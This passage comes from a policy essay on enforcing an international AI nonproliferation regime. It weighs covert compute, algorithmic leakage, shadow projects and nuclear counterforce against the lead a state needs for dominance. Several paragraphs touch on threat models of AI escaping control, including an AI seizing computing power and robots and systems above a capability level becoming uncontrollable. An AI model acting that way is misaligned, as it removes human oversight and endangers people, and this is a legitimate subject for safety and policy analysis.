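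### Growth or a halt

The enforcer's decisions about its own AI also change the threat. Under Plan A, licensed companies keep adding chips in monitored data centers. A covert project with 500,000 H100e would have 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. If monitored computing power then doubled every year for five years, the same chips would make up less than 0.01% of the total.

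Under Plan A, companies would also publish their AI research, and Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that other countries and companies should be able to catch up with the frontier. The United States would then give up much of its national lead. The two enforcing powers would rely instead on the gap between monitored and hidden computing power, which can grow even if neither country is ahead of the other. This considerably strengthens the lower-bar claim, since such a regime might need a lead only to get the other side to negotiate.

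Under a full halt, nobody else would be training frontier models, so a hidden project would have all the computing power devoted to that purpose. In a discussion of the scenario, one author at the AI Futures Project considered a covert project with 100,000 chips and thought it would bring little geopolitical advantage under Plan A. Under a halt lasting decades, however, the project's algorithms might be 10 to 100 times as efficient by 2040 as in 2030. The project might then be a few years from fully automating AI research, with superintelligence a few years after that. The author didn't think it was obvious which plan would be safer.

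A commenter in that discussion proposed a more drastic halt, in which states would destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. The commenter thought espionage would have an over 70% chance of uncovering a covert project, and expected governments that had already destroyed their own equipment to bomb the project. The commenter also believed that most chips break after about five years, but failure rates from Microsoft and Meta suggest that they last longer.

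The commenter's better argument is that a covert project could do more with its AI under Plan A, because the world would be full of robots and large data centers. A state with a secretly superior AI could try to seize a few percent of that computing power and connect its AI to the robots. Under a halt, it would first have to build factories and drones, and other states would probably notice. So an AI may need to be more capable to be dangerous under a halt. That is less reassuring about harm that takes little industry, such as an engineered disease.

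The same commenter doubted that the United States or China would try to cheat under such a halt, because both would be afraid of AI. Another participant replied that fear would only lead them to agree on a lower limit, and that each could still gain power over the other by slightly exceeding it. The reply is sound if each state fears only its rival's AI, but a state that expects to lose control of its own AI has less to gain from cheating.

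A halt might also tempt groups other than states. A commenter responding to MIRI suggested that a Latin American drug cartel might pursue superintelligence once everyone else had stopped, perhaps with help from researchers who had lost their jobs. A MIRI researcher replied that governments would crack down on chip smuggling and that few people know how to do frontier development. A cartel would struggle to run 100,000 chips unnoticed, but the example becomes more plausible if a few hundred are enough.

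Growth in the number of chips becomes dangerous if the agreement collapses. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, the researcher Tom Davidson has criticized the plan for adding "dry tinder", meaning more chips that companies could quickly redirect to dangerous research. Kokotajlo accepts that a new race could start with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power, and wants states to destroy the data centers built since the agreement if it breaks down. They seem to have little reason to do so, since each would be giving up its best equipment just as it stopped trusting the other. A state that had dismantled its chip industry could not restart so fast. The commenter who proposed dismantling it thought that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years.

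Growth therefore reduces the danger from a hidden project but makes an open breakdown more dangerous. Plan A puts the chance of a breakdown by 2040 at roughly 50%, and that of a successful covert project at roughly 10%. On those estimates, an enforcer should not choose growth only because it makes hidden chips less important. The years of safety research that growth allows would also have to justify the choice.

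### Algorithms that reach hidden projects

A covert project can read published research even if it can't use the chips in a monitored data center. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* explains that the plan would therefore have regulators heavily limit algorithmic progress. Some kinds of progress would leak less easily than others. For example, a large collection of training tasks is harder to copy than a new model architecture, which a paper can describe in a few pages.

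One critic of *AI 2040* objected that controls on giant data centers would not stop researchers from discovering and publishing a much more efficient learning algorithm. The critic favored restricting publication. Another participant pointed out that the American and Chinese governments would still learn of the algorithm if each could observe the other's laboratories, and that both could then use it in secret. Restricting publication would therefore keep the algorithm from small groups, but not from the two states most capable of running a covert project.

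It is unclear how much regulators could slow algorithmic progress. According to an account in the discussion, one of the plan's authors agreed on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, since transparency alone would not discourage research enough. A commenter doubted that regulators could do more than halve the pace. In the commenter's example, an Indian company publishes a vague description of a new training method. By the time American officials understand its effect, European and American companies have copied it and no government wants a diplomatic fight.

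If algorithms would otherwise improve threefold per year, halving the pace would still leave them 243 times as efficient after ten years. If no chips wore out and every improvement leaked, a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e could then do work that would have required about 120 million H100e at the start. That is more than the roughly 100 million H100e available for all legal AI research in 2029 in the scenario. At Rahman's slower rate of 50% per year, the figure would be about 29 million.

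So a covert project can become more capable every year while its share of the world's computing power shrinks. The shrinking share is reassuring if the danger is that an evader overtakes everyone else, because the licensed companies would be even further ahead. It is much less reassuring if the danger is that nobody can control a system above some fixed level of capability. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for loss of control than for conquest.

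After a large algorithmic breakthrough, the hidden chips would be enough almost regardless of their number. One commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* assumed that a human brain performs about one quadrillion operations per second, which is roughly what one H100 can do. On that assumption, the 1.5 million H100e in the project's median estimate of hidden chips would match about 1.5 million brains if someone found an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. Nobody knows whether the assumption is right. *Plan A* treats such leaps as rare.

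### A supervised shadow project

An enforcer that halts its own AI development knows less and less about what a hidden project could achieve. After ten years, nobody would know from experience whether 50,000 H100e were still harmless. MIRI discusses a proposal for international authorities to run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they expect an evader to have. If that project took 36 months to approach a dangerous capability, the enforcer would have an estimate to use in the timing condition and could adjust its compute thresholds before the danger arrived.

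The MIRI researcher takes no firm position on the idea. In some ways, a shadow project is like hiring people to attack one's own computer network to find its weaknesses. But the authorities might create the system that the agreement exists to prevent, in pursuit of a rival that may not exist. If supervision made that work safe, the researcher argues, states would probably not want a halt and could allow supervised development everywhere.

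A shadow project would also provide better evidence of danger than of safety. If it advanced quickly, the enforcer would know that an evader could too, but if it advanced slowly, a covert team might still have had a better idea. The enforcer could get an earlier warning by using more chips than the evader. If speed grows with the square root of computing power, a shadow project with twice the chips would achieve in about 25 months what takes the evader 36. But it would also bring the danger forward by almost a year, and any leaked methods would help real evaders.

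Under Plan A, the authorities would have less need for a shadow project, because licensed companies would already have trained models well beyond what a covert project could build. The companies' published research would show roughly what each level of computing power makes possible.

### The search in a disarming strike

Premise 5 is weakest if dominance means disarming a nuclear rival. If the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding and destroying each one, the probability of destroying all of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and on average five survive. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance against each.

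An enforcer of AI nonproliferation can find one project this year and another the next, but an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power has to find every launcher at the same moment, because any that survives can fire back. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment told Rodriguez that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so one that escapes would probably deprive the attacker of any meaningful victory. The attacker also cannot test a complete strike beforehand, so a president whose advisers claimed to know the location of every Chinese weapon would have to decide whether to believe them without such a test.

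The attacker's task is easier than the enforcer's in one respect. The attacker knows that the weapons exist and often has a fair idea of how many there are and what they look like, since states show off mobile launchers in parades. An enforcer looking for covert AI projects may not know whether there is anything to find. If the attacker has located 99 of 100 known launchers, it knows that one is missing, but an enforcer that has located three covert projects can tell whether there is a fourth only from gaps in its chip inventory.

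Analysts disagree about whether AI could make such a strike feasible. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* concludes that it could in the mid-2030s, if AI automates much of weapons research and makes large satellite networks far cheaper. The most feasible case it describes is a surprise attack in peacetime, when silos, bombers and most mobile launchers are in known places and only a few submarines are at sea. If five submarines were the only hidden targets and the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each one, it would have a 77% chance of destroying all five. It would also have to destroy the rest of the rival's arsenal before the rival could launch it.

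The analysis relies on missile defense to deal with whatever survives. The United States currently has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 96% chance of stopping each one. A single submarine could launch far more than 11. The defense envisaged in the analysis would therefore have thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space. But even a defense that stopped 99% of 200 warheads would, on average, let two through.

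An attacker trying to destroy a rival's missiles could tolerate a few survivors if its missile defense were good enough. Similarly, an enforcer of AI nonproliferation might tolerate a covert project it had found too late if its own AI were superior enough to contain the project. Both would need a much larger lead than the search alone requires.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more doubtful about a strike. They told Rodriguez that AI could help analysts process satellite images and sonar data, but that seawater blocks nearly all radar and modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided underwater. The defending state would also respond, often with simple measures such as decoys or netting over roads. They expect the outcome to depend on whether AI advances faster than states adapt. A rival would see a vast missile defense being built but might not notice better analysis of existing intelligence.

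The more optimistic analysis estimates that an attacker with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build a working capability, on the grounds that the attacker could develop new technology faster than the defender. But it is a qualitative study of technical feasibility, and its plan needs many untested systems to work together the first time. It is reasonable evidence that AI might eventually threaten nuclear deterrence, but weak evidence that a lead of a few years would be enough to do so.

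### Dominance without finding every weapon

A state might dominate its rivals without disarming them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance," which would let a state subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly" that would overturn it. Its examples of subnuclear weapons include advanced drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. An attacker could use either without finding any submarines, so premise 5 is more plausible for this kind of dominance.

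Nuclear weapons would still limit what the dominant state could demand. Winter-Levy pointed out to Rodriguez that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over matters that Russia considers vital, because Russia can threaten to escalate. A nuclear power that saw its AI program as essential to its survival could make the same threat. Subnuclear dominance might therefore require a smaller lead than denial only because it achieves less, and it might not let the dominant state close a rival's data center.

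An attacker could instead try to disable the networks through which leaders order a nuclear launch. It would not have to find every launcher, but it still could not test the attack on the real network. A state could also build its new capability openly and wait for its rival to give in. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* suggests that a rival might do so without a fight if it were convinced it could not survive a war. The state would need only a convincing threat, but the publicity would give the rival time to develop countermeasures.

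Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival states would sabotage a project that seemed likely to bring dominance, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They consider sabotage relatively easy and call the resulting balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If they are right, a state seeking dominance also has to hide or defend its own project while it builds its lead. That makes dominance harder to achieve, but the threat of sabotage does not help against small, well-hidden projects.

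### One campaign or enforcement without end

A disarming strike has to succeed once, but an enforcer has to keep finding covert projects for as long as they could be dangerous. An enforcer with a 1% chance of failing each year would have about a 10% chance of failing within ten years and a 26% chance within thirty. To keep the thirty-year chance below 5%, it would have to reduce the yearly chance to about 0.17%.

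This is one reason Plan A is supposed to last little more than a decade. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START and New START missile treaties held for a few decades, while the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. The hope is that by about 2040, people will have AI systems they can trust to prevent dangerous defection. An enforcer with a believable end date needs a smaller margin than one that expects to police the world indefinitely.

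Military dominance may also require continuing effort. Winter-Levy reminded Rodriguez that the United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars after years of trying to impose its political preferences. A state that used advanced AI to disarm its rivals would also have to stop them from secretly building their own, because even one successful covert project could end its dominance.

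The objection's conclusion therefore depends on what dominance means. *Demonstrating Restraint* defines a decisive strategic advantage as a position that a state can keep indefinitely. If dominance means the same thing, it includes denial and so requires at least as large a margin as denial does. The comparison can reverse only if dominance is temporary or limited.

### Three possible outcomes

Depending on the conditions, denial could still require a smaller margin than dominance, a larger one, or the same one.

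| Condition | The lower bar stands | The comparison reverses | The two bars merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | High enough that only large projects count | So low that sites with a few dozen chips count | Low enough that ordinary industrial buildings could hold a project |
| Access | States agree to inspections, including at undeclared sites | Even compelled inspections would miss too many projects | The rival refuses inspections that would probably find a project |
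| Error tolerance | The enforcer can usually repair a miss | One miss is fatal | A miss is serious enough that observation from outside is inadequate |
| Computing power a dangerous project needs | More than an evader can hide, or so much that a hidden project would need many years | A small part of what an evader can hide | An amount that an evader can hide from satellites but not from inspectors |

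The earlier numbers can illustrate all three. Suppose that a lead of 24 months would bring dominance and that the enforcer wants a 95% chance of stopping a covert project in time. The 24 months is hypothetical, and nobody has a reliable figure. If hidden projects advance at a tenth of the speed of open ones and agreed inspections give a 4% monthly chance of detection, denial requires a lead of eight months, still far less than the 24 required for dominance.

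If hidden projects advance at half the speed of open ones, denial requires a 40-month lead, and the comparison reverses if dominance requires only 24 months. But a state that became dominant after 24 months could use its power to improve the search. If compelled inspections raised the monthly chance of detection from 4% to about 7%, a 24-month lead would be enough for denial too. A reversal therefore requires that dominance needs only a short lead and does little to help find hidden projects. It also requires that a longer lead would help with denial. If a dangerous system could run on a few chips that nobody can track, denial may be impossible at any lead, and a state would gain nothing by waiting to get further ahead.

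Suppose that hidden projects advance at a tenth of full speed, but the rival refuses inspections, which reduces the monthly chance of detection to 1%. The enforcer would need a lead of about 30 months to reach the same 95% chance of detection. But with a lead of 24 months, it would already be dominant and could force the rival to open its buildings. Denial and dominance would then both require a 24-month lead, so the claim that denial requires a smaller lead would fail, although the comparison would not reverse.

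This last outcome especially matters for the strategy in which one country races ahead and then imposes limits on everyone else. An enforcer acting alone might have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent before it could search properly. The United States and China acting together could demand access from most other countries at far less risk, because those countries have no nuclear weapons. But they would still have to rely on consent to inspect each other.
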